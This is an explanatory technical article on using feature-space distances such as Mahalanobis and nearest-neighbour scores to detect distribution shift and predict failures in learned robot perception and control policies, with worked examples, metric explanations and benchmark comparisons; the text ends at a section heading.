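# Feature-space distance from training data as a sign of distribution shift in robot perception

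## What feature distance measures and how it relates to out-of-distribution detection

Feature distance measures how far an observation lies from a neural network's training data, using the network's internal representations rather than the raw sensor readings. In robotics, a large distance serves as a warning that the robot may be in a situation unlike those in its training data, where learned perception and control can fail without notice. They tend to work in situations that resemble the training data. Measuring feature distance is one method of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which aims to identify individual inputs that do not come from the training distribution, i.e. the range and relative frequency of situations that supplied the training data.

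A robot arm that learned to clear tables from demonstrations recorded in one kitchen might later work in another. Its policy, the learned program that maps observations to actions, might receive a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. The policy processes the image in layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous list, and the last layer outputs a motor command. An engineer chooses a layer before the last and uses its list as the observation's feature vector (its features, for short). ResNet-50, an image classifier often used in this research, has 2,048 numbers in its last layer before the output. For OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model (VLA, a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions), *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) averages the image part and the text part separately and joins the two averages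 into a vector of 8,192 numbers.

Earlier, the engineer ran the training images through the same network and kept their feature vectors. A monitor, a program that scores each observation while the robot runs, compares the new vector with the stored ones. The score may be the nearest-neighbour distance, from the new vector to the closest stored one, or the Mahalanobis distance, from the mean of the stored vectors, scaled by their spread in each direction. In this example, the engineer held some images from the old kitchen back from training to use as calibration data. These score between 2 and 5, so the engineer set the alarm threshold at 6. The engineer could use conformal prediction to choose a threshold that bounds the false-alarm rate, provided that new data resemble the calibration data. The first image from the new kitchen scores 11, and the monitor raises an alarm. The score doesn't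 identify the cause, which could be the marble worktop or the evening light, or predict whether the arm will drop the cup.

### Why features and not pixels

Comparing a new image with the training images pixel by pixel is a poor way to judge whether a change matters to the robot. Moving the camera by a centimetre changes a large share of the pixels, though the task is the same and the policy may cope easily. A clear drinking glass in front of the gripper changes few pixels, but the arm could knock it over. Pixel distance therefore rates the camera movement as the larger change, even though the glass is more likely to cause a failure. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) explains more generally that both distances and probability distributions are hard to model for inputs with as many dimensions as an image, so researchers often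 work in a learned feature space instead.

A network trained to grasp mugs from many angles has to produce similar commands for all those views, so its later layers tend to place them close together and to keep apart images that call for different commands. This isn't guaranteed. Sinha and colleagues point out that a manipulator could learn to identify objects by their background, since cooking items usually appear in kitchens, and then fail on a pan that lies on a sofa. The features of such a policy encode the sofa as much as the pan, so a new background moves the feature vector a long way. This large distance is arguably useful, because the policy does depend on the background, even if its designers didn't intend it to.

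Features can lose information that a person would notice at once. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examines why plain black or single-colour images sometimes get a Mahalanobis distance small enough to count as normal. Such images contain little variation, so they often produce small activations throughout the network and therefore a short feature vector. In many networks, short vectors get a small distance whatever the image shows. With one network, the distance failed 14 of 17 tests on artificial noise images that should be easy to detect. Rescaling every feature vector to length one before computing the distance eliminated these failures.

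### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system receives in use and its training distribution. It is usually a property of many observations rather than one. The training data follow a joint distribution p(x, y), where x is an observation and y is the right output, here the right action. This distribution factors into p(x), how often each observation occurs, and p(y | x), which output is right for that observation, and either factor can change.

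Covariate shift means that p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. The new kitchen looks different at night, but the right way to grasp a given mug is the same as by day. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) divides changed appearance into two kinds. The first is corruption of the image by fog, darkness or a defective sensor. (Engineers look for sensor defects with hardware-health monitoring, which checks sensors, motors, power, timing and calibration for physical or electronic faults.) The second is familiar objects with unfamiliar attributes or in odd positions, such as people in winter coats when a pedestrian detector was trained in summer, or a truck lying on its side. The distinction matters in practice because denoising or a backup camera can help with fog but not with the winter coats.

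New kinds of object are a separate case. Ferreira and colleagues use the example of a dog that crosses the road in front of a network trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes whose list of classes has no dogs. The network must assign the dog's pixels to some class on the list, so it will label them wrongly. In the kitchen, the new object could be an air fryer that appears in none of the demonstrations. The terminology is inconsistent. Ferreira and colleagues call this case novelty and reserve "semantic shift" for the winter coats and the overturned truck, whereas Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, follow the OOD benchmarks and use "semantic" for inputs whose classes are absent from the training set.

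Concept shift is a change in how the right answer depends on the input. In the second kitchen, the clean plates belong in the left cupboard instead of the right, though the view of the sink is much the same. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone whose actuators slowly degrade, which makes a learned model of its motion dangerously inaccurate. A distance computed from the camera image cannot detect such a change on its own, however well it is tuned, because it depends only on the image, which may not have changed.

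Finally, the proportions of the correct labels can change while the inputs with each label look the same as before. Sinha and colleagues call this label shift and give the example of a pedestrian detector that is moved to a country where more people walk. Every frame there may lie close to the training data even though the mix of frames is new.

### An unusual input, a changed stream, a failing robot

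The pedestrian case shows that "is this input unusual?" and "has the stream of inputs changed?" can have different answers. The stream can change even when no single image is unusual. Suppose 10% of the training images show the kitchen in the evening, but 60% of the new household's images do because it runs the robot mostly after work. Accuracy will fall if the policy was always weaker in the evening. Alarms can also occur when the stream hasn't changed. If the engineer sets the threshold so that 5% of ordinary images exceed it, a thousand ordinary images will produce about 50 alarms. Two hundred alarms in a thousand images would be evidence of a change, but, as Sinha and colleagues stress, successive observations in a robot's work are not independent. At ten images a second, 200 alarms may come from one open cupboard door in view for twenty seconds.

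Detecting a distribution shift is different from predicting whether the robot will fail, which is what its owner cares about. Sinha and colleagues distinguish comparing distributions from what they call functional uncertainty, which concerns where a particular model is competent. A model can do badly on rare inputs even when the test and training distributions are the same, because the finite training set held few examples of them. Ferreira and colleagues would judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it catches rather than the unusual inputs it flags, because some OOD data are harmless and some in-distribution data are not.

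Zhu and colleagues ran OpenVLA on ten simulated manipulation tasks and altered the conditions in seven ways: background, camera, lighting, image noise, object layout, wording of the instruction and the robot's starting state. Of the 1,400 altered rollouts (complete attempts at a task), 751 succeeded and 649 failed. A perfect detector of altered inputs, used to predict failure, would therefore have raised 751 false alarms. The near-even split depends on how severe the alterations were, but it shows that how unusual an input is can be almost unrelated to whether the robot is about to fail, within a set of shifted inputs. A monitor therefore needs other evidence to tell which unusual inputs will lead to failure.

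### How researchers score a detector

Suppose a monitor gives three images from a new kitchen scores of 9, 7 and 4, and five images from the old kitchen scores of 6, 5, 3, 2 and 1. Pairing each new-kitchen image with each old-kitchen image makes 15 pairs. The new-kitchen image has the higher score in 13 of them, because 9 and 7 are higher than all five old-kitchen scores and 4 is higher than three. The fraction 13/15, or 0.87, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the monitor scores a random positive case, here a new-kitchen image, above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the monitor tends to score negative cases higher.

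The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but somewhat less relevant to a robot, which needs one. Precision and recall describe a monitor at a given threshold. With the threshold at 3.5, the monitor flags five images, including all three from the new kitchen, so its precision is 3/5 and its recall is 1. At 6.5, it flags only the images with scores of 9 and 7, for a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3. A precision-recall curve plots these pairs for every possible threshold.

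If the old-kitchen images were a hundred times as common, with the same spread of scores, the AUROC would still be 13/15. At the threshold of 3.5, however, the monitor would flag 200 ordinary images (those that score 5 or 6) along with the three real cases, and precision would drop from 60% to 3/203, about 1.5%. Robots spend most of their time in ordinary situations, so a monitor can have a respectable AUROC even when nearly all its alarms are false. This problem is visible in precision-recall figures but not in the AUROC.

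Benchmark papers often add a third figure, FPR95. In the version Müller and Hein use, it is the share of OOD inputs that pass a threshold set to let 95% of normal inputs pass, so lower is better.

The meaning of an AUROC also depends on which cases count as positive. Zhu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.945 for separating altered from unaltered starting inputs, and 0.850 for separating failing from successful rollouts among the altered ones after the robot has executed 60 actions. Their input detector is a classifier trained on examples of altered inputs, not a distance. Only the second value measures how well failures are detected, so a paper that quotes only the first gives no evidence about failure.

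### Where the method comes from

The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced this distance in 1936, long before the networks it is now used with, to judge the similarity of skulls from their measurements. Skull measurements vary together, since a long skull tends to be a large one, so a difference that is ordinary along one combination of measurements may be unusual along another. The same is true of the numbers in a feature vector, which is why the measure was so easy to apply to them.

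Recognising inputs unlike the training examples was long called novelty detection. In an early use in robot navigation, *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) built a vision-guided robot that drove 50% faster than a safe baseline policy in familiar kinds of surroundings. In novel surroundings, it fell back on cautious behaviour and could safely collect data for later training. Like a modern monitor, the system combined a learned policy, a way to judge familiarity and a fallback.

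In the same year, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel published the baseline that researchers compare with nearly every later method. According to Krumpl and colleagues, the baseline uses the classifier's highest output probability as the score and treats a low value as a sign of an OOD input. In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced a method based on the Mahalanobis distance. As Müller and Hein describe it, the method computes the mean feature vector of each training class, estimates one spread that all classes share, and scores a new input by its distance to the nearest class mean. Lee's group used features from both early and late layers, but most later researchers used only the last layer before the output.

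### Other families of OOD scores

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) sorts detection scores into those based on a classifier's outputs, those based on its features, and those based on generative models. Distance is a feature-based score. The alternatives measure different things, so they disagree with distance in predictable cases.

Output confidence is based on the class probabilities. A classifier multiplies the feature vector by each class's weights to get one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_C into probabilities exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The Hendrycks–Gimpel score is the largest of these probabilities. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) explains what this score leaves out by splitting the feature vector into a part along the predicted class's weights, which determines that class's logit, and a remainder at right angles to it.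 ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so its features can move in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. Movement in those directions changes the feature distance but not the confidence. Conversely, an ordinary image of something halfway between a mug and a bowl gets low confidence even though its features lie among the training features.

As expected, confidence is the better guide to a network's own mistakes. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 scores on 56 versions of ResNet-50. Softmax confidence separated correctly from wrongly classified ordinary images with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with only 0.63 for nearest-neighbour distance. Nearest-neighbour distance separated OOD images from ordinary ones well (0.88 overall), and its performance hardly depended on whether the network had classified the ordinary images correctly. Confidence scored 0.91 on this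 second task when the ordinary images were correctly classified, but 0.68 when they were not. Many robot policies output continuous motions and have no class probabilities, so a robotics team may not be able to use softmax confidence.

The energy score also uses the logits but skips the normalisation. It is log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and a low value suggests that the input is out of distribution, though some papers reverse the sign. Logits of (10, 0, 0) and (2, −8, −8) give the same softmax probabilities, but their energy scores are about 10 and 2, because the second input activated every class more weakly. The energy score differs from feature distance in the same cases as confidence does, since both depend on the features only through the logits.

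A density model estimates how probable each input, or each feature vector, is under the training distribution. If the model is a single Gaussian (a bell curve) in feature space, its log-probability is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the two scores rank all inputs identically. The rankings can differ when the training features form separate clusters and the density model is flexible enough to represent them. An observation in the gap between two clusters can be close to the overall mean, and so have a small Mahalanobis distance from it, while the more flexible model assigns it a low probability. Nearest-neighbour distance also marks such an observation as unusual.

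Reconstruction methods compress an input and rebuild it, assuming that a compressor fitted to the training data will rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly. Recent versions use diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise, and examine either errors in filling masked regions or the path the denoising takes. The simplest version keeps only the directions in which the training feature vectors vary most and measures what is lost. A vector that differs from the mean only along those directions has zero reconstruction error however far away it is, so this method can miss an extreme example of a familiar kind of variation that distance would flag.

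An ensemble is several networks trained separately for the same task, and the score is how much they disagree. Sinha and colleagues list ensembling among the approximations that take less computation than a full Bayesian treatment, which would weigh every model compatible with the data. Disagreement can be high on a familiar but ambiguous scene whose feature distance is normal, and low on a strange scene if all the networks make the same mistake. Five networks take about five times the computation of one, while a distance monitor reuses features that the robot's policy already computes.

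### How the families compare on an image benchmark

Detection scores are usually tested on OpenOOD, a public benchmark suite that *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) expanded. A classifier trained on one collection of photographs receives images from that collection mixed with images from others that share none of its classes, and the test measures how well the score separates the two groups. "Near" OOD sets resemble the training classes and are much harder to detect than "far" sets, which do not. For a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.76 on near sets and 0.89 on far sets in the 2023 results. The suite mainly tests whether a score detects new kinds of object, rather than familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, such as a mug under strange light. Sinha and colleagues caution that results on such datasets often leave it unclear what will happen to a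 robot.

Three recent comparisons cover the main post-hoc scores, which don't require retraining the network. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) averages results over four training datasets and takes its baseline values from the 2023 edition. Yang and colleagues average over five pairs of network and training dataset. Müller and Hein average over 44 networks trained on ImageNet, most of them recent.

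| Score | Reads | AUROC, Park and colleagues | AUROC, Yang and colleagues | FPR95, Müller and Hein (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | outputs | 0.844 | 0.792 | 52.7% |
| Energy | outputs | 0.854 | 0.806 | 53.0% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | features | 0.862 | 0.727 | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | features | 0.725 | 0.745 | 42.5% |
| Mahalanobis, features rescaled to length one | features | not tested | 0.836 | 34.9% |
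| ViM (reconstruction residual plus energy) | both | 0.855 | 0.816 | 41.9% |

None of the three includes an ensemble or a density model of raw images, so the table is silent on those.

The plain Mahalanobis distance ranks last of these six scores in one column and well above both output scores in another. The length of the feature vectors partly explains this. Müller and Hein found that in networks where the distance fails, lengths vary far more than a bell-curve model allows, and rescaling the vectors improved the result in 41 of their 44 networks. They were testing their own method, but others have since confirmed the gain. Yang and colleagues, who propose a rival score, found that rescaled Mahalanobis was on average the best of 16 existing scores. Their own score, which adds a membership test on the discarded part of the features to the energy score, reached 0.849, compared with 0.836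 for rescaled Mahalanobis. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports that on ImageNet the rescaled version was the single best score in 34% of comparisons and the plain version in 6%. Rescaling also helped on the smaller image collections that make up most of the study, but rarely enough to reach the leading group.

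Another reason nearest-neighbour distance scores poorly in Yang and colleagues' column is that, for ImageNet, they let every method store only about 1% of the training images, roughly 13 per class. With that 1%, its AUROC on one vision transformer (a newer type of image network) was 0.448, which is worse than guessing. It fell to 0.370 with 10% of the images and rose to 0.778 with all of them. A robot monitor that relies on a few hundred demonstrations may well be closer to the 1% condition than to the full one, so the column with the better scores may overstate how well the distance would work on a robot.

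The best family of scores also depends on how far the inputs have shifted. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked 22 scores, mostly on small images. Probability-based scores led at catching misclassified ordinary images on every type of network. On convolutional networks, the older type that includes ResNet-50, energy and similar logit scores led for near OOD sets, and scores that use the geometry of the features did relatively better as the sets moved farther from the training data. Vision transformers did not show this pattern, and scores based on reconstruction error or on the residual were in the leading group at every degree of shift.

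Even with the type of network held fixed, no score is best in every case. Krumpl and colleagues attribute 34% of the variation in AUROC across their experiments to the kind of OOD data and 21% to the pairing of a particular score with a particular training recipe, far more than either the score or the recipe explains alone. Detection improved with classifier accuracy up to the level of the standard ResNet-50, then slipped slightly under the newer recipes that push accuracy higher. For networks trained with such recipes, they recommend scores that use distances or feature statistics, including nearest-neighbour distance, as more stable. Distance scores can still fail badly on some networks. In Müller and Hein's results, the plain Mahalanobis distance let through 49.5% of OOD images on one ResNet-50 and 95.5% on another with the same architecture, which had been trained with a contrastive method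 that pulls images of the same class together in feature space. After rescaling, the second network let through 44.5%, fewer than the first.

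## Choosing which features to measure

The same distance formula can work much better on one set of features than on another, as Müller and Hein showed with two ResNet-50s. The features f(x) of an observation x also limit what any formula can detect. If a new scene x′ has the same features as a familiar scene x, so that f(x′) = f(x), then every distance computed from those features is the same for both scenes, and x′ appears as normal as x.

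An engineer can take features from the policy itself, from a general image encoder that someone else trained on a large and varied collection of pictures, or from an encoder trained specially for the monitor. To compare them, suppose that the kitchen arm learned to clear mugs from bare worktops. One evening a checked cloth covers the worktop, and a clear drinking glass stands between the gripper and the mug. The arm copes with the cloth but will knock over the glass. (The scene is an illustration, not an experiment.)

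### The policy, a general encoder or a special one

Using the policy's own features adds little computation. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) added a distance on last-layer features and a check on planned motions to two VLAs. The time per decision rose from 136 to 139 milliseconds on X-VLA and from 77 to 78 on π₀.₅. Last-layer features are also relevant to the robot's behaviour, because a change that doesn't affect them can't alter its actions. If the demonstrations came from worktops of many colours, the cloth may barely change these features.

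The glass is hard to detect because no demonstration contained one, so nothing in training required the policy to represent it. If the policy's features hardly change when the glass is present, the arm moves as though the space were empty, and the distance from the training data stays small. Policy features are therefore least useful for detecting hazards that the policy doesn't respond to. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, argue that anomalies in a policy's embedding indicate failure better than anomalies in the raw observations. That is plausible for changes that disturb the policy, but much less plausible for the glass.

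Their evidence comes from five manipulation tasks. They froze the policy's image encoder and trained a small novelty detector on top of it, using 50 successful rollouts per simulated task and 10 per real one. Averaged over the tasks, the detector's scores were, as desired, clearly higher for failures in ordinary conditions than for successes in altered ones. It was less impressive as an alarm, with a balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) of 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

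A general encoder is not trained for the robot's task. DINOv2 was trained on unlabelled images and CLIP on matching images with their captions, which encouraged both to represent cloths, glasses and many other things. The glass is therefore more likely to change these features than the policy's. The same is true of the cloth, which fills much more of the picture, and of a person walking past. CLIP may be the weaker choice for fine geometry, because captions rarely include details such as whether a gripper is one centimetre or three from a handle.

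In *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret built such a monitor on frozen features from ResNet-18 or DINOv2. It stores the mean and spread of each feature in the demonstrations, for each patch of the image and each moment of the task, and scores a new frame by how far its patches lie from the best-matching moment. Its AUROC for separating unusual frames from normal ones was 0.867 on a soldering task and 0.705 on a varied set of ten household and industrial tasks, compared with 0.826 and 0.652 for the best competing detector. When the team counted frames with harmless changes, such as stray screws on the bench, as normal, the share of normal soldering frames that the monitor did not flag fell by 23 percentage points. They added a vision-language model to distinguish harmless anomalies from failures. Their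 results don't separate the two encoders, so they are no basis for preferring DINOv2 to the much smaller ResNet-18.

If an encoder is trained for the monitor, its features depend heavily on the training objective. An autoencoder, for example, learns to compress and rebuild the robot's own images. Its error is a sum over pixels, so a large cloth affects it far more than a nearly transparent glass. The encoder may also have been trained on very few scenes. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used 83 normal recordings for training and validation, from a two-armed robot that a technician steered remotely to plug in data-centre cables. The distance to the nearest normal example in an autoencoder's features caught 55% of the failures, mostly dropped cables.

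Their own monitor caught 95%. It uses a frozen general encoder, NVIDIA's Cosmos Tokenizer, and trains only a small model (about 570,000 parameters) to predict the next moment from recent images, joint readings and commands. The score is the model's uncertainty about that prediction, not a distance. The test included only nine failures and seven normal runs, and the model received a history that the autoencoder did not, so the result can't be attributed to the encoder alone. Still, with 83 recordings, training a small model on top of a frozen encoder looks better than training an encoder from scratch.

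### How a novel input ends up among familiar ones

The loss of the glass in the policy's features is an example of feature collapse, in which a network maps a novel input onto the features of a familiar one. A toy network with a single feature shows how it happens. Describe each observation by two numbers, the mug's position a and the amount of glass in the way g, and let the feature be

h = w₁a + w₂g.

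In every demonstration, g = 0. Training adjusts w₁ because errors in the motion depend on the mug's position. These errors don't affect w₂, which is always multiplied by zero, so weight decay (a common training term that shrinks weights that don't reduce the error) pulls w₂ towards zero. Once w₂ = 0, a scene with a = 3 and g = 5 has the feature 3w₁, the same as that scene without the glass, so the nearest-neighbour distance is zero.

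Variation in the training data can have the same effect. If the mugs come in many colours and the right motion never depends on colour, training removes colour from the features. This helps with grasping, but it also means the features can't distinguish a red-hot pan handle from a cold one when the two differ only in colour. In a real network the collapse is usually partial, since a glass has edges and highlights that resemble things the network does represent.

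In neural collapse, described in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), a classifier's features for each class converge on the class mean late in training. The features of an unfamiliar object that the network mistakes for a mug may then lie very close to the mug mean. The study found that adding CenterLoss, a penalty that draws each class together, made OOD detection on images worse. However, it also cites work in which rescaling the features to length one brought on neural collapse earlier and improved detection. Tight clusters of training data therefore harm detection only when novel inputs land inside them.

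For robots, the closest evidence is *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025), which found that ordinary fine-tuning on robot actions collapses a VLA's representations compared with those of the vision-language model it started from. The paper proposes adding a training term that keeps the VLA's visual features aligned with those of a general vision model, and reports that this helps the policy generalise. Aligned features might also suit a distance monitor better, but that needs a separate test.

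### Networks that preserve distances

Three methods from 2020 and 2021 attack collapse directly by constraining how the network may stretch or shrink differences between inputs. They aim for constants L and U, both above zero, such that for any two inputs

L·‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ U·‖x − x′‖.

The lower bound forbids collapse. The upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from throwing the features far away.

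SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) gets both bounds from residual blocks, which output their input plus a correction, x + g(x). If the correction changes by at most c times as much as the input, with c below 1, the block's output changes by between 1 − c and 1 + c times as much as the input. Spectral normalisation enforces this by scaling down any weight matrix that stretches its input too far. SNGP also replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features. DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) uses spectral normalisation with an ordinary classifier, and after training fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, much as the Mahalanobis method does. DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) instead adds a training penalty when the network's output responds too strongly or too weakly to small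 input changes, and scores an input by its distance to the nearest class centre.

All three need only one network at run time, which is a clear advantage over an ensemble. The main drawback is that the engineer has to train the network with the constraint and can't add it to a finished policy. Spectral normalisation adds little computation to each training step, but DUQ's penalty requires second derivatives and slows training considerably.

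The guarantee also weakens with depth. With c = 0.5, sixteen residual blocks in a row (the number in ResNet-50) guarantee only that a difference keeps 0.5¹⁶, or about 0.000015, of its original size. And because ‖x − x′‖ is a distance between pixels, the constraint preserves a one-centimetre camera shift more strongly than it preserves the clear glass. It is best treated as a way to discourage collapse during training, though it also encourages the features to keep some information they ought to discard.

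None of the six robot monitors in this section uses such a network. Ward and colleagues cite the SNGP paper as related work but don't use the method as a baseline. The method would be hard to apply to a large policy. A team would have to impose the constraint on a pretrained model with billions of parameters (π₀.₅ has 3.6 billion) without damaging what it already does well. Standard attention layers, unlike the residual corrections above, also have no finite limit on how much they can stretch the distance between inputs when those inputs are unrestricted. It is not yet known whether the approach would help a VLA monitor. An engineer with a finished policy has simpler options, such as reading an earlier layer or adding a general encoder.

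### Which layer, and what to average

Collapse increases with depth, so earlier layers should keep more information about the scene and later ones more about the task. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the best layer-by-layer test on a robot policy in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, training a failure detector on each of OpenVLA's 32 layers using simulated household tasks. Layers 20 to 31 generally did better than early ones, but the good layers differed by only about three percentage points in balanced accuracy. Averaging all the layers matched or beat the best single layer, at 85.2% on tasks in the detector's training set and 83.4% on others.

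This result applies only partly to a distance, because their detector learned from labelled failures and could give more weight to the features that predicted them. A distance uses the features without learning which ones predict failures. The result still suggests that an engineer needn't search hard for a perfect layer. For image classifiers, *Don't Collapse Your Features* also favours combining depths, using Mahalanobis distances on features from several scales.

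Averaging over parts of the image is riskier. A version of DINOv2 that cuts a 224-by-224 image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels produces 256 feature vectors, and many monitors average them into one. If the glass covers four patches and moves the features of each by 10 units in the same direction, the average moves by 40/256, or about 0.16. Slightly dimmer light that moves every patch by 1 unit in the same direction moves the average by 1, about six times as far. If the monitor also averages over two cameras and only one has the glass in view, the effect of the glass is halved. A monitor that keeps the patches separate and uses the largest change would measure 10 for the glass and 1 for the light.

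Averaging over patches can work when the change affects the whole image. Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *Act, Think or Abstain*, averaged over all patches and then all cameras, and still got useful scores from data that mixed simulated tasks with recordings of real robot arms. In soldering, where anomalies are small and local, Rolland and colleagues found a marked benefit from giving each patch its own threshold.

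A similar choice arises for VLAs that plan several actions at once, such as X-VLA and π₀.₅, which produce one feature vector, or token, for each planned action. Seligmann and colleagues compared using a single mean and spread for all tokens with using a separate mean and spread for each position in the plan. With X-VLA, separate statistics raised the area under the precision-recall curve on all six real tasks, including from 0.67 to 1.00 on a kitchen task and from 0.74 to 0.98 on one with a mixer. With π₀.₅, they helped on five tasks. The result on the sixth is unclear because the same configuration scores 0.78 in the ablation and 0.58 in the main results. The team suspects that planning the tenth action needs different features from planning the first, so a vector that is normal at one position can be unusual at another.

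Both policies also generate a motion by refining random noise, so their features vary even when the observation doesn't. Computing the monitor's features from one fixed noise sample at the first refinement step avoids this. For a novelty detector on π₀.₅'s features, switching to this fixed sample from random noise at all steps raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.49 to 0.73. The choice of sample can matter a good deal, however, so it would be sensible to try several. On the kitchen task with π₀.₅, the distance averaged 0.62 over three samples, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.82.

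### Joint positions and the instruction

Joint positions are worth monitoring because a camera may not show that a wrist joint is five degrees from where it should be. A separate distance for the joints, with its own threshold, works better than appending them to the image features, which tends to hide joint errors. Suppose there are 768 image features and 7 joint angles, all independent and scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance of an ordinary observation from the mean is then about 775, with a standard deviation of about 39. A joint that is 5 standard deviations off adds roughly 24, which is too little to distinguish from normal variation. For the joints alone, the squared distance is normally about 7, with a standard deviation of about 4, so an increase of 24 is easy to detect.

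Monitoring joint data alone can work well on some tasks but poorly on others. Seligmann's group tested RAPT, a monitor that predicts the gripper's position and state from their recent history, without images. With X-VLA, RAPT's area under the precision-recall curve was at least 0.93 on three tasks, close to that of the full VLA-FAIL monitor. On the kitchen task, it was 0.52, while VLA-FAIL reached 1.00.

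Language also needs care, because demonstrations often repeat a handful of instructions word for word. The stored text features then form a few tight points, and any rewording looks far from them. Izzo and colleagues left text out of their nearest-neighbour score for this reason. They tested the other combinations on features from the vision-language part of two VLAs, taken from the first frame before the robot moved. A small network turned the distances into a choice between acting, reasoning further and abstaining. In the table, "mixture" is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest of three Gaussian clusters. The score is macro F1, which combines precision and recall and averages over the three choices.

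| What the small network received | SmolVLA | π₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Text, mixture distance | 54.8% | 55.0% |
| Vision, nearest-neighbour distance | 73.9% | 74.6% |
| Vision, mixture distance | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| Vision and text joined, mixture distance | 85.8% | 87.5% |
| All of these distances together | 71.4% | 73.3% |
| The joined features themselves, no distance | 62.3% | 62.8% |

Joining the instruction to the image added about 1.5 points, after the team scaled each part to length one so that neither dominated. Changing the distance measure on the same visual features made a difference of more than 10 points. Using every score at once did much worse than using only the best one. These figures are slightly artificial because the team created the middle category, "reason further", by blending the features of successful and failed attempts. The low value of text alone is easier to trust,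 because "put the bowl on the plate" is the same instruction whether or not a glass is in the way.

### A rule for choosing, and a check

A reasonable default is to use the policy's own features from a late layer, with separate statistics for each token and a separate distance for the joints. These features take almost no extra computation and relate directly to the robot's behaviour. If the policy fails to respond to a hazard that matters, it makes sense to add patch features from a frozen general encoder, though these are likely to raise more false alarms. Training a new model is worthwhile mainly when the problem shows only over time, or in signals that neither network receives.

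Whichever features they choose, engineers should apply a known harmful change and check whether the distance moves. Ward and colleagues give an example using Push-T, a simulated task in which a policy pushes a T-shaped block into a slot. They forced failures by recolouring the block orange or green, or by halving or removing its friction, and recorded 512 failed rollouts for each change alongside 512 normal ones. Their monitor's uncertainty was generally higher under the altered conditions. Testing both kinds of change is useful because a single image can show the new colour, but a change in friction appears only in how the block slides.

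For the kitchen arm, the engineer would record perhaps thirty runs with the glass in place, confirm that the arm hits it, and score the runs with each candidate set of features. If the images with the glass score between 2 and 5, as ordinary images did, those features are a bad choice for this hazard, however well they do on a benchmark. The cloth serves as a control: if the glass scores 7 and the cloth 12, any threshold that catches the glass will also raise an alarm at a new tablecloth. Passing this test shows only that the features work for the changes tested, so the tests should include the failures that the owner fears most.

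When the distance doesn't change, the same recordings can show where the information is lost. If the glass changes the patch features but not their average, averaging removes the information. If it changes the early layers' features but not the late ones', the policy's later layers discard the information, and using an earlier layer or a general encoder may recover it. If it changes no layer's features, even in a general encoder, the engineer should check whether the glass is visible to the camera.

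## Computing the distance

The monitor computes a single score for each new feature vector that measures its distance from the training data. Here z is the new vector, d is the number of features, and r₁, …, rₙ are the n stored training vectors. Every formula for this score relies on an assumption about how the training vectors are spread out. If that assumption is wrong, a strange observation can get a lower score than the training data.

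### Distance to a mean

The formula that takes the least computation is the Euclidean distance ‖z − μ‖ from a feature vector z to the mean μ of the training vectors. It treats a deviation of a given size as equally unusual in every direction, which makes sense only if the training vectors are spread equally in all directions around the mean.

The Mahalanobis distance corrects for the cloud's shape:

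D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ)).

S is the covariance matrix, with the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features off it. Multiplying by the inverse of S divides each squared deviation by the variance in its direction. For two uncorrelated features with mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25, the formula reduces to √(z₁²/4 + z₂²/0.25). The point (4, 0) then has a distance of √(16/4) = 2, and the point (0, 2) has a distance of √(4/0.25) = 4, even though the second point is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance. For the kitchen arm, the first feature might track the mug's position along the worktop, which varied a lot in the demonstrations, and the second might track the camera's tilt, which hardly varied. A slight camera tilt would then give a larger distance than a mug at the far end of the worktop.

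The entries off the diagonal matter as well. If two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the point (2, 2) has a distance of 2.1 and the point (2, −2) a distance of 8.9, because the training data almost never show one feature high and the other low. Some monitors keep only the diagonal of S to save samples and memory. This gives the standardised Euclidean distance, which is 2.8 for both points. (Many papers leave out the square root, which changes the numbers but not the ranking.)

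### When the training data form clusters

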